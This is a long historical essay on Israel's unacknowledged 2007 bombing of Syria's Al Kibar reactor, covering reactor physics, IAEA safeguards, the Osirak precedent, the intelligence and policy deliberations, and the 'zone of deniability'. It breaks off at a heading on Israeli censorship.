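# The 2007 Strike on Syria's Al Kibar Reactor and the Politics of Silence

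## Plutonium reactors, safeguards and the 1981 strike on Osirak

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at Al Kibar, a remote site near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel admitted the raid only in 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not strike back, and most other governments said almost nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In September 2026, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, it confirmed that judgement and reported about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal, according to *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026). IAEA documents call the site Dair Alzour.

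Strategists have argued ever since about whether the silence kept the raid from turning into a war. The question has lately also drawn interest from writers on artificial intelligence, some of whom propose sabotage or bombing to stop a dangerous AI project. People in both debates also cite Israel's June 1981 bombing of a reactor in Iraq, which Israel announced at once and the whole Security Council condemned. Both reactors alarmed Israel partly because of their physics.

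### How a reactor turns uranium into plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Few states have the industry needed for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. A state can avoid enrichment by using plutonium instead. In Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear security, points out that natural uranium metal is not directly usable in a weapon but that a state could process it further into plutonium.

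A reactor makes plutonium as a by-product of running. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. One of these must split another uranium-235 atom to keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the others and becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into neptunium and then plutonium-239.

Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that a chain reaction dies out unless a material called a moderator slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many, so reactors that use it need enriched fuel. Very pure graphite absorbs few, which allows a graphite reactor to run on natural uranium. A state that cannot enrich uranium can therefore still obtain bomb material.

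Al Kibar was modeled on the small reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea, which began operating in 1986. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (2014) describes the Yongbyon core as 300 tonnes of graphite and 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal in about 8,000 rods cased in magnesium alloy. Carbon dioxide gas carries heat from the core to water from a nearby river. Britain built larger reactors of this type in the 1950s, and Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, called the designs largely unclassified and the reactors fairly easy to build. That judgment needs some qualification, because Albright thought North Korea had relied little on imports, while the institute later reported that it had acquired many goods abroad.

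How much plutonium such a reactor makes depends almost entirely on how much heat it generates. Albright gives the rule for weapons-grade plutonium, the kind with few of the heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design:

plutonium per year (kg) = thermal power (MW) × share of the year at full power × 365 × 0.0009

A reactor with a heat output of 25 megawatts that runs at full power for 80 per cent of the year, or 292 days, generates 25 × 292 = 7,300 megawatt-days of heat. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it produces about 6.6 kg of plutonium a year.

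The 0.9 figure can vary by up to 10 per cent, which gives a range of 5.9 to 7.2 kg. Albright considers 80 per cent close to the maximum for the Yongbyon reactor. At 60 per cent, near the historical average for commercial reactors of this type, the yield drops to 4.9 kg. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) gives a similar estimate for Yongbyon, up to 6 kg a year.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a nuclear explosive can no longer be excluded. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. At 6.6 kg a year, a reactor would produce that much in about 15 months, and at 4.9 kg a year in about 20. The same formula explains a rule of thumb, which the NTI attributes to the IAEA, that research reactors below 25 megawatts cannot produce a significant quantity. A 25-megawatt reactor running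 nonstop for a year would make 8.2 kg.

A bomb can contain less than 8 kg of plutonium. The 8 kg figure allows for losses in processing, and the Institute for Science and International Security assumes 2 to 5 kg per weapon. On that assumption, a year's output at Al Kibar could have supplied at least one bomb, though it would have been below the IAEA's threshold. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told reporters in 2008 that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to Christian Today's *CIA says Syrian reactor capacity was 1-2 weapons per year*.

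Not everyone accepted the 25-megawatt figure at first. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, counted 56 channels in a photograph of the Syrian core against 97 at Yongbyon, and estimated that the Syrian core had about a fifth of the volume. A core that size would have produced little more than a kilogram of plutonium a year, so a bomb would have taken many years. But Albright had put the number of fuel channels at Yongbyon at 812, so the 97 openings there can hardly have been individual fuel channels, which makes the comparison doubtful. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimated that the Syrian core had 843 fuel channels beneath 79 access ports, and a power of perhaps 25 megawatts or more.

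A larger doubt is how Syria would have extracted the plutonium. It forms inside the fuel, and 6.6 kg spread through 50 tonnes of uranium is only about 130 grams a tonne. To get it out, a state must dissolve the highly radioactive rods and separate the plutonium chemically, a step known as reprocessing. North Korea's reprocessing plant is 180 metres long and six storeys high. In 2026 the IAEA listed Syria's undeclared facilities as the reactor, a fuel factory and a fuel store, with no reprocessing plant. The calculation therefore estimates how fast Syria could have made plutonium, but is little help in estimating when it could have had a bomb.

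### What Syria had to declare

According to NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview*, Syria signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and ratified it a year later. The treaty commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of them, and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Syria's safeguards agreement covers all uranium and plutonium in peaceful nuclear activities anywhere under its control. Before 2007, the only reactor Syria had declared was a 30-kilowatt research reactor supplied by China, with less than 1/800 of Al Kibar's estimated power.

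Al Kibar was not yet running when it was bombed, and according to information given to the IAEA, no nuclear material had been put into it. But a state must give the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and the IAEA concluded that Syria should have declared the reactor under Articles 42 and 43 of its safeguards agreement and under Code 3.1, which covers timing. Syria replied that the site was military and non-nuclear, so it owed no further information. The IAEA answered that such agreements contain no exemption for military sites.

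The arrangement is weak because routine inspections go to the places a state has declared. The IAEA can demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needs a reason to look, and the state has to let inspectors in. In February 1993 its Board of Governors, the body of member states that supervises its work, demanded special inspections of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. Albright recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March, before the deadline, and inspectors did not get in.

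The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA adopted in 1997, was an attempt to fix this. A state that accepts it must supply much more information about its nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more locations. The IAEA can then work towards the "broader conclusion" that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Syria had no such protocol in force when it built the reactor, so the IAEA could vouch only for the material Syria had declared. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had a protocol in force alongside a comprehensive agreement, and the IAEA could draw the broader conclusion for only 75 of them.

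An Additional Protocol might not have exposed Al Kibar by itself, because a government prepared to hide a reactor would presumably have left it out of the longer declaration the protocol requires. The protocol would have helped most once somebody had tipped off the IAEA, because inspectors could then have asked for access and taken samples without the confrontation that a special inspection brings.

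### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a gas-graphite reactor and a reprocessing plant from France. France refused but agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that used ordinary water and highly enriched uranium. The French named the reactor Osirak. Iraq was a party to the NPT, the reactor was under IAEA safeguards, and French technicians worked on the site.

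Whether Osirak could have given Iraq a bomb is still disputed. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged reactor in 1982, argued that collecting enough plutonium there would have taken decades. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon and wanted to keep looking for a non-military solution. Prime Minister Menachem Begin instead acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years, and in October 1980 his cabinet voted ten to six to attack.

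On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, flew more than 1,600 kilometres over Jordanian and Saudi territory and dropped sixteen bombs on the reactor in under two minutes. At least eight bombs hit the dome. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died.

Begin's government announced the raid at once. Two days after the attack, he took full responsibility for it at a press conference in Tel Aviv and called it "anticipatory self-defense at its best". On American television a week later, he said that it would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel". The precedent is known as the Begin Doctrine, under which Israel will use force to stop an enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction. The raid came three weeks before a general election, and the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, accused Begin of playing politics. Begin's party won by a single seat.

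The attack on Osirak drew a quick international response, and nothing comparable followed the 2007 strike. On 19 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". It called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, and it recognised Iraq's right to redress. The United States voted in favour and held back four F-16s bound for Israel. The IAEA's members suspended technical assistance to Israel, and in November the General Assembly condemned the raid as an act of aggression.

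These penalties were limited. Washington released the aircraft after two months and blocked punitive measures at the UN, and a proposal to expel Israel from the IAEA failed. Iraq did not retaliate, even though Begin had publicly humiliated Saddam Hussein. It was in the first year of its war with Iran, and an Iranian raid in April had badly damaged its air force. Osirak is therefore hard to use as evidence about silence, because Israel publicized the strike without starting a war, and Iraq's weakness may explain that better than anything Israel said or did not say. The clearer harm came later, as many historians think the bombing led Iraq to pursue its weapons effort in secret.

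### Covert, clandestine and unacknowledged

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, but they describe different kinds of hiding.

A clandestine project is one whose existence is secret, such as the reactor at Al Kibar. Syria did not declare the reactor, and the IAEA's analysis of a photograph of the building supported the allegation that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise its shape.

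A covert act is one whose sponsor stays hidden, even if the act itself is visible. In April 1979, at La Seyne-sur-Mer on the French coast, a bomb wrecked core structures awaiting shipment to Iraq for the Osirak reactor. No government claimed responsibility.

In an unacknowledged strike, outsiders know or strongly suspect who the attacker is, but the attacker does not officially admit it. This was the case after the raid of 6 September 2007. According to the NTI, Israel stayed officially silent in the days and weeks that followed, Syria quietly protested the violation of its airspace, and the public learned the explanation mainly through leaks from American and Israeli officials.

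An act can move from one of these categories to another. Several authors have since attributed the bomb at La Seyne-sur-Mer to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, so an operation that began as covert now looks like an unacknowledged one.

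## How Israel and the United States found the reactor and chose what to do, 2004 to August 2007

In 2001, American analysts received information that pointed to dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and high-level Syrians, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the Federation of American Scientists' transcript of a briefing given when Washington published its case in April 2008. By 2003 the analysts thought the dealings were probably nuclear, judging by the people involved, but did not know where the work was going on. In 2005 they heard of a joint project around Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, and in satellite images of the region they found a large building near the Euphrates whose purpose they could not work out. Only later could they trace the nuclear contacts back to 1997, when Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father,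 was still president.

Michael Hayden gives a slightly earlier date. According to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, an interview about his memoir, his notes show that American imagery analysts marked the site as "enigmatic" in 2004. That same year the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, picked up transmissions from the Deir ez-Zor area to North Korea. The senders used a North Korean code that the CIA could not break, so analysts knew that someone in the area was in contact with North Korea but not why.

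The building was hard to recognize as a reactor because it had no large power supply, ventilation system or visible cooling system, and the false walls and roof hid its resemblance to the reactor at Yongbyon. Syria was also careful with its communications. General Muhammad Suleiman, an aide to Assad, ran the project outside the regular armed forces and sent his orders on paper, in envelopes sealed with wax, by motorcycle courier. Ynet reports that even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor.

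Some people in Washington were suspicious anyway. Vice-President Dick Cheney wrote in his memoir that he had asked for years about reports of North Korean nuclear officials travelling to Syria. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), writing with Cheney's former adviser John Hannah, recall in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that analysts acknowledged the reports but, lacking hard evidence, had low confidence that the two countries were cooperating on nuclear work.

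In Israel, the suspicion began with military intelligence. The fullest account is Middle East Forum's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor*, which the Israeli researcher Ori Wertman based partly on interviews with Ehud Olmert, the prime minister, and Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence. Yadlin's staff noticed the isolated building in the summer of 2006, and by 1 November they judged that it probably had a nuclear use. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, and his deputy disagreed. They thought Syria lacked the scientific knowledge to build a reactor, and certainly could not build one without Israel noticing. Yadlin kept pressing, and in early March 2007 Olmert authorised the Mossad to target the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission.

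### The photographs from Othman's computer

For *The Silent Strike*, published in the *New Yorker*, Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials. In his account, Othman was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors when Mossad agents entered his lodgings while he was out, copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour and left no trace. They obtained about three dozen colour photographs from inside the Al Kibar building, some of which showed North Korean workers.

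Other writers put the theft in London. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* cites Israeli and German press reports that the Mossad got into a Syrian official's laptop there in 2006, which held construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) cites a third version, from a popular history of the Mossad, in which agents planted spyware on a laptop in a London hotel in July 2007.

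The account that Israel obtained the first photographs in Vienna in March 2007 fits the other evidence best. July is too late, because Dagan had already shown them in Washington in April. London in 2006 is hard to reconcile with Dagan's doubts that winter, since he would hardly have dismissed Yadlin's theory if he already had the proof. Israel may have broken into more than one computer. The Vienna accounts also differ slightly. Makovsky says Dagan reported to Olmert on 8 March, and Wertman says 13 March.

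The story of the theft rests almost entirely on Israeli sources and on journalists who spoke to them. Hayden said Dagan never told him where the pictures came from, and that his staff guessed they came from a careless Syrian scientist's computer. Yadlin, in a 2026 interview that Al Majalla quotes, mentioned only "an operation with a Syrian scientist".

The content of the photographs is more certain, because the Americans checked it themselves. President George W. Bush told Hayden to be sure and to let nothing leak, two instructions that were hard to reconcile. Analysts found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched those in satellite images of the site. They also built a three-dimensional computer model of the reactor. They suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture, but judged the rest authentic. Hayden then gave the material to a "red team" of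 analysts new to the case. According to Zenko, in *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, they had to explain why the building was not a reactor, why it was not for weapons plutonium and why North Korea was not involved. They could not do it. A former official told Makovsky that they concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

Israelis still argue over whether the late discovery was a failure. Syria had begun building the reactor in about 2001, and a former Israeli intelligence chief told Ynet that missing it for so long was comparable to failing to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973. *The attack on nuclear reactor in Syria* (2018), Strategic Study India's analysis of the Israeli agencies' role, takes the opposite view because they found the reactor before it began operating. Both views can be right, since Israel found the reactor in time to bomb it but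 with only months to spare.

### What the Americans were sure of

On 17 June 2007 Bush met his senior advisers in the White House residence, in a meeting kept off his public schedule. Hayden gave them four judgements and stated his level of confidence in each.

| Judgement | Confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite images |
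| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear matters for about ten years | High | A decade of reports on visits, purchases and contacts |
| North Korea helped to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the raid | The Yongbyon design, a cargo shipment in 2006, North Korean nuclear officials in the area |
| The reactor is part of a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead found |

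Doran writes in *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of the journalist Yaakov Katz's history of the affair, that Hayden expressed high confidence in the first three. The 2008 transcript records medium confidence in the third, as does the account a participant gave Bob Woodward of the *Washington Post*.

The fourth judgement caused the most trouble, partly because "low confidence" sounds like "probably not". Intelligence officials believed the judgement and used the term to mean that they had little evidence for it. They could think of no other use for the reactor, which had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, but they had found no reprocessing plant and no team designing a bomb. Hayden wrote in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that he had told the president outright that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

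Woodward reported that Hayden had also shaped his presentation to discourage an attack, because he thought the intelligence was weak. Hayden denied it. Abrams and his co-authors, who had taken part in the deliberations, also rejected Woodward's account and wrote that Bush's advisers had few doubts about what Syria was doing.

Jeffrey Lewis, the founder of Arms Control Wonk, raised a better objection in the site's *Revisiting Bush’s Decision on Al Kibar* (2011). He could not see why anybody found the missing plants reassuring when the agencies might not know where they were. Later evidence partly supports him. American analysts in 2007 had not identified the fuel factory on the IAEA's 2026 list, and Al Majalla reports that planned reprocessing was part of the programme. The plants therefore seemed to be missing at least partly because American analysts did not know about them, and Bush's decision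 relied heavily on their apparent absence.

### The choices in Washington

Dagan brought the photographs to Washington in mid-April, although *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (Abrams, 2013) dates the White House meeting to May. Olmert soon asked Bush to have American aircraft destroy the building. A small group of officials, given the deliberately dull name "Drafting Committee", worked out the options. They could not take documents out of the Situation Room.

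Cheney wanted an American strike, which he argued would show Syria, North Korea and Iran that the United States would not tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons. Bush had warned North Korea in October 2006 that he would hold it fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear material, and Cheney thought Bush had to act on that warning. None of the president's other most senior advisers agreed with Cheney, though some officials a rank below did.

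Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, opposed him. They feared a regional war while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gates joked to a colleague that every administration gets one pre-emptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already fought its one. Rice also wanted to protect diplomatic efforts, including talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference planned for the autumn. Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006 had made her less confident in its military judgement.

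In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback", according to GPS Daily's *Bush says resisted Israeli pressure to bomb Syria site*. He also considered a secret ground raid but decided that getting a team in and out with enough explosives was too risky. Hayden told Ynet that a ground raid was attractive because its low profile might have kept Syria from going to war, but that planners worried about captured soldiers and doubted that a team could carry enough explosives to destroy the whole building.

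The remaining option was to expose the reactor publicly. In the plan Bush chose on 12 July, an envoy would give Assad an ultimatum to start dismantling it, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would supervise the work. Olmert and Rice would announce the discovery together and refer it to the IAEA and the United Nations, while the United States kept force in reserve. In Hayden's version, Syria would have had only days or weeks to comply.

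Several members of the Drafting Committee had doubted from the start that this would work. Assad could stall the inspectors until the reactor was running or, as Abrams told Makovsky, put a kindergarten next to it. Hayden thought a public deadline would also give Assad time to take hostages from among the 7,000 or so Americans in Syria. And the Americans could not make their case without the Israeli photographs, which Dagan would not release.

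Some officials thought Israel should carry out the strike itself. Gates strongly opposed this and, according to Wertman, suggested warning Olmert that a unilateral strike could put Israel's whole relationship with the United States at risk.

### Olmert's answer

Olmert had pressed his case in person on 19 June. An excerpt from Katz's history *Shadow Strike* describes Bush explaining that a strike was hard to approve because no weapons team had been found. Olmert replied that the only two atomic bombs ever used in war had been dropped from aeroplanes, and that Syrian planes could be over Israel within a minute of taking off, so Syria could be a threat without a missile warhead. He still had to rely on the possibility that a weapons team existed somewhere in Syria's secret research centre, but his larger point was that Israel could not wait to find out.

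Bush telephoned Olmert on 13 July to say he had chosen diplomacy. Olmert replied that the decision was disappointing and that Israel would act. By Olmert's account, Bush then said that the United States would "not get in your way" and promised silence. According to Daily Alert's (2013) summary of an article by Abrams, who was in the White House at the time, Bush told his staff to drop the diplomatic plan and say nothing so that Israel could go ahead. Katz reports that Gates was furious and complained that Israel was holding America hostage.

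American officials said in 2008 that Israel had neither asked for nor received a green light for the strike, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *Bush*, Bush denied in his memoir that he had encouraged it. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush had shown no red light either, and that "Olmert saw it as green." These accounts are compatible, because Bush declined both to attack and to stop Israel. His order of silence also gave the Israelis one of the things they most needed.

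Both governments accepted that Syria was building a reactor. Wertman writes that the CIA doubted the Israeli reports, but the results of the agency's own checks make it unlikely that its doubts lasted beyond the first weeks. The two governments disagreed mostly because they measured the time left differently. American officials counted the time until Syria could have a bomb, which they thought was still long, and Hayden recalled Bush concluding that the danger was not imminent. Israeli officials counted the time until the reactor started, which was only weeks or months.

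### Why Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started

Fresh natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, but once a reactor runs, the splitting atoms leave intensely radioactive fragments. A bomb that broke open the core would scatter them. Israel's atomic energy commission estimated that contamination of the Euphrates from a running reactor would endanger millions of people. The river flows into Iraq, where American troops were stationed.

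In early June 2007 Olmert's ministers learned that Syria was building two channels between the reactor and the river, one to bring in cooling water and the other to carry away heated water. According to the 2008 briefing, workers finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August. After that, no visible step remained before startup, and American analysts had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time, although they thought weeks or months of testing were likely. The Israeli military wanted to attack by September or October, before the reactor started and before winter made a possible war harder to fight.

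Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but resisted the deadline. He said Israel could still bomb it soon after it began operating, and that the army needed more time to prepare for war. Olmert answered that the world would never forgive Israel for waiting until the reactor was radioactive. He and Yadlin also suspected Barak of waiting for a report on the 2006 Lebanon war that might force Olmert from office. The motive is plausible, since a June poll projected that Olmert's party would fall from 29 seats to 11 and Barak's would rise from 19 to 29. But Eliezer Shkedi, the air force commander, found it hard to believe that a former chief of staff would do this.

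Barak also had a serious military objection. He said the first of the two plans he saw was discreet enough to avoid retaliation but might not destroy the reactor, while the second would destroy it but would probably start a war. He told the planners to find a better option. The Americans had faced much the same problem when they considered a secret ground raid.

### Hayden, Dagan and the zone of deniability

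Assad's likely reaction was the hardest thing to judge. The Osirak precedent was little help, because Iraq was already at war with Iran and had no border with Israel. Syria bordered Israel and had missiles with chemical warheads that could reach anywhere in the country.

Hayden's analysts expected war. Assad had withdrawn his troops from Lebanon in 2005 under international pressure after the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri, and Hayden thought Assad could not survive another humiliation. "Out of weakness, he would have to show his strength," Hayden told Ynet.

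Dagan drew the opposite conclusion. He thought Assad wanted a nuclear weapon to match Israel but had always avoided fighting Israel directly. A war would also force Assad to reveal that he had broken the NPT and hidden a reactor even from his ally Russia. If Israel attacked quietly and did not embarrass him, Dagan said, Assad "would not do anything".

The two men were closer than these forecasts suggest, because both thought humiliation was what would push Assad into war. Hayden said in 2011 that the CIA had kept the reactor secret partly so that Assad would not feel publicly humiliated and obliged to respond if it was attacked. CIA staff who worked on the case later had a coin made with their slogan, "No core, no war", meaning that the reactor must go without a wider conflict. The two men disagreed about whether a strike could spare Assad the humiliation, and Dagan's forecast that he would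 not fight was conditional on silence. Hayden has since said that Dagan was right and his own analysts were wrong, but the raid alone cannot establish whether Assad held back for the reasons Dagan gave.

Israeli officials called the idea the "zone of deniability", or sometimes the "zone of denial" or "room for denial". If nobody claimed the strike, Assad could tell his people that nothing important had happened, and he would not have to choose between war and disgrace. Accounts differ on who thought of it. Polymeropoulos writes in *Book Review* that Katz credits military intelligence with pressing for it. Makovsky describes psychologists who had studied Assad for years on the army's behalf, and Hayden credits Dagan with understanding Assad. All of these accounts date from after the forecast had come true, when people may have had reason to claim credit. But the idea shaped decisions before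 the strike. At dinner on 19 June, by Katz's account, Olmert told Cheney that if Israel carried out the strike, the United States should stay quiet to avoid provoking Assad. Cheney, who wanted Iran to hear about it, disagreed completely.

Officials had some evidence for this, since Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war in Lebanon even though Israel was fighting his ally Hezbollah. In April 2007 he had also told the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, that he was willing to open secret peace talks with Israel. The site was remote, so a strike would probably kill few civilians and have few witnesses.

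The forecast affected the choice of how to attack as well as the decision to say nothing. Planners considered a broad air attack, a much smaller one and a ground assault by special forces. They nicknamed the two air options "Fat Shkedi" and "Skinny Shkedi", after the air force commander. The army, the Mossad and the foreign ministry all favoured a low-signature operation, one that would give Syria and others as little as possible to react to.

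Olmert allowed that the forecast might be wrong. He ordered the army to prepare to end a war quickly if one came, and told the security cabinet on 8 August that the strike might lead to a confrontation with Syria but was worth the risk. He also cited a recent boast by Assad that the regional balance of power would change within months. By the time Shkedi showed him a plan on 31 August, commandos had brought back soil from the site containing traces of uranium. Israeli officials took this as a sign that the reactor would soon start. Olmert called the security cabinet to a meeting on 5 September.

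## The strike of 6 September 2007 and the private message to Assad

On 5 September the security cabinet voted for the strike, with only one minister, Avi Dichter, abstaining. It left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Olmert and Barak had added handwritten lines to the resolution to make clear that the strike could lead to war. The army's chief of staff then advised the three ministers to attack that night with the "Skinny Shkedi" plan, the smaller of the two air options, and they agreed. Makovsky writes that one of Olmert's aides had told the White House on 1 September that preparations were almost complete. Israel had also informed MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, but gave neither the United States nor Britain the exact time.

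### The raid and the disputes over its details

In Makovsky's account, four F-15s and four F-16s took off just before midnight and flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then east along the Syrian-Turkish border to avoid radar. Olmert, Barak and Livni watched from an underground command centre in Tel Aviv, which would have become Olmert's bunker if the strike had started a war. Between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m. the pilots radioed the code word "Arizona" to report that they had dropped seventeen tons of explosives on the target, and all the planes later returned.

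Hersh (2008), in *A Strike in the Dark*, wrote that "at least four" fighters crossed into Syria. According to Ynetnews's summary of a 2009 article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, ten jets set out, three turned back on orders, and seven flew on, disabling a radar station on the way. Makovsky and *Der Spiegel* disagree about how many planes took off and how many reached Syria, but Hersh's minimum is compatible with both accounts.

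There are several explanations of how the planes got through. Makovsky says they used standard electronic jamming. Press reports said that Israel broke into the Syrian air-defence network and fed its operators a false picture of the sky. In May 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* cited European sources who claimed that Israel had triggered a hidden "kill switch" in the Syrian equipment. In 2013 a former major in the Syrian air force said that air-defence units around Deir ez-Zor detected the planes and were immediately ordered to stand down. If he was right, the deception did not fully work, and Syrian commanders decided before the bombs fell not to fight. Israeli officials say that Syria launched no missiles, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

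The accounts also disagree on whether Israeli soldiers were at the site that night. The *Sunday Times* reported in September 2007 that commandos from Shaldag, an air force special unit, had arrived the day before the strike to mark the building with lasers. Makovsky mentions no troops that night, but he puts a special-operations team within a mile of the site in June, taking photographs and collecting soil. Other reports date the soil collection to mid-August and say the team left early because Syrian soldiers had spotted it. Journalists may have merged two or three missions into one.

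Syria said the raid killed nobody. Mounir Ali, a spokesman for its information ministry, said the Israelis "didn't even kill a goat". Makovsky writes that the raid killed at least ten workers, and perhaps as many as three dozen. The *New York Times* reported in October 2007 that North Korean technicians were among the dead, and according to some reports ten North Koreans died. Syria's denial gave Syrians one less reason to demand revenge.

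### The calls to Bush and Erdogan

While the planes were flying home, Olmert telephoned Bush in Australia and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore". According to Polymeropoulos's summary of Katz's book, Bush told Olmert after the strike that the United States would back Israel militarily if fighting broke out. Olmert therefore did not have to rely entirely on Assad staying calm.

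Olmert's call to Ankara was the more important one for the theory of silence. Israel Against Terror's *The Story of 'Operation Orchard'* (2009), a blog's copy of the *Der Spiegel* article, describes how Olmert called Erdogan as soon as the air force reported that it had destroyed the target. Olmert explained what had happened and asked him to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate another nuclear plant but planned no further attack. Erdogan was a natural messenger because he had sounded Assad out that spring about secret peace talks.

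The message also contained an offer, but accounts of its terms differ. Bergman's *WikiLeaks*, an article on leaked American documents, cites *Der Spiegel* as reporting that Israel would "keep a low profile" if Assad did not retaliate. Other retellings add that Olmert promised not to draw attention to the raid if Assad did the same. Syria did not retaliate, but it kept only loosely to the second version, because it publicly accused Israel the same day of entering its airspace.

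The three reports of the call amount to one source, because Bergman and Ynetnews both took the story from *Der Spiegel*. The details can only have come from Olmert, Erdogan or people close to them. Despite his interviews, Makovsky describes no call to Erdogan that night. He writes that Olmert briefed Erdogan in London on 23 October, almost seven weeks later, about the attack and Israel's motives.

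Some evidence does support a Turkish channel. On 10 October the *New York Times* reported that Israel had shared its file on the reactor with Turkey, and that Turkish officials had taken it to Damascus and confronted the Syrians. So Turkey probably carried information between the two governments before the London meeting, though this does not show whether Olmert called on the first night or what he offered.

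The timing affects what Assad knew when he had to decide how to respond. If *Der Spiegel* is right, he learned within hours that the raid was over and that Israel did not mean to boast about it. If there was no call, he had to work this out from Israel's behaviour while he waited to see whether more planes were coming.

Later contacts through Turkey were just as discreet. Assad agreed to indirect peace talks, which began in Ankara in February 2008 and lasted until December. Israelis told Makovsky that the two sides never discussed the strike.

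### What Syria said, and the missile alert

Syria commented publicly before Israel did. On 6 September its state news agency announced that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace and that air-defence units had confronted them. It said the planes had left after dropping munitions in "deserted areas" without causing damage. Syria also wrote to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, to complain of a breach of its airspace, but a UN spokesperson said Syria had not asked for a Security Council meeting.

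The official story then changed several times. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz, 2007), a survey of the first eight weeks of public reactions, records most of the versions.

| Date in 2007 | Who gave the explanation | What the planes had hit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | State news agency | Empty land |
| A few days later | Walid Moallem, the foreign minister, who showed European diplomats photographs | Nothing |
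| 30 September | Farouq al-Shara, the vice-president | An Arab League agricultural centre, which denied it |
| 1 October | Assad, in a BBC interview | An unused military building |
| By 10 October | Syrian officials replying to the Turks, according to the *New York Times* | A depot for strategic missiles |

Bashar Ja'afari, Syria's ambassador to the United Nations, kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing, even though his president had said otherwise. Syrian accounts of the strike varied, but officials consistently denied that the country had a secret nuclear site. When an interpreter at a UN disarmament meeting in October made it sound as if a Syrian delegate had admitted to one, Syria immediately issued a correction.

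Assad's interview was the most significant of these statements, because he confirmed that Israel had bombed a building in Syria. He said that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, but he gave reason not to expect an immediate military response, saying that retaliation did not mean "missile for missile and bomb for bomb" and might be political.

Syria may have come closer to war than its public statements suggested. According to Bergman, the leaked documents show that in March 2008 Olmert told visiting American congressmen, including John Boehner, that Syria's mobile missiles had been on full alert after the strike and that Assad had chosen not to fire them. "That took discipline," Olmert said. Bergman also writes that the missiles carried chemical warheads, but the remarks he attributes to Olmert mention only the alert. Olmert was in a position to know, since Israel had good reason to watch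 those missiles. He also had a reason to stress the danger, because the closer Syria had come to firing, the better his forecast about Assad looked. The alert is plausible, but without a Syrian account or the underlying intelligence, it rests on his word.

### Israeli censorship and the leaks

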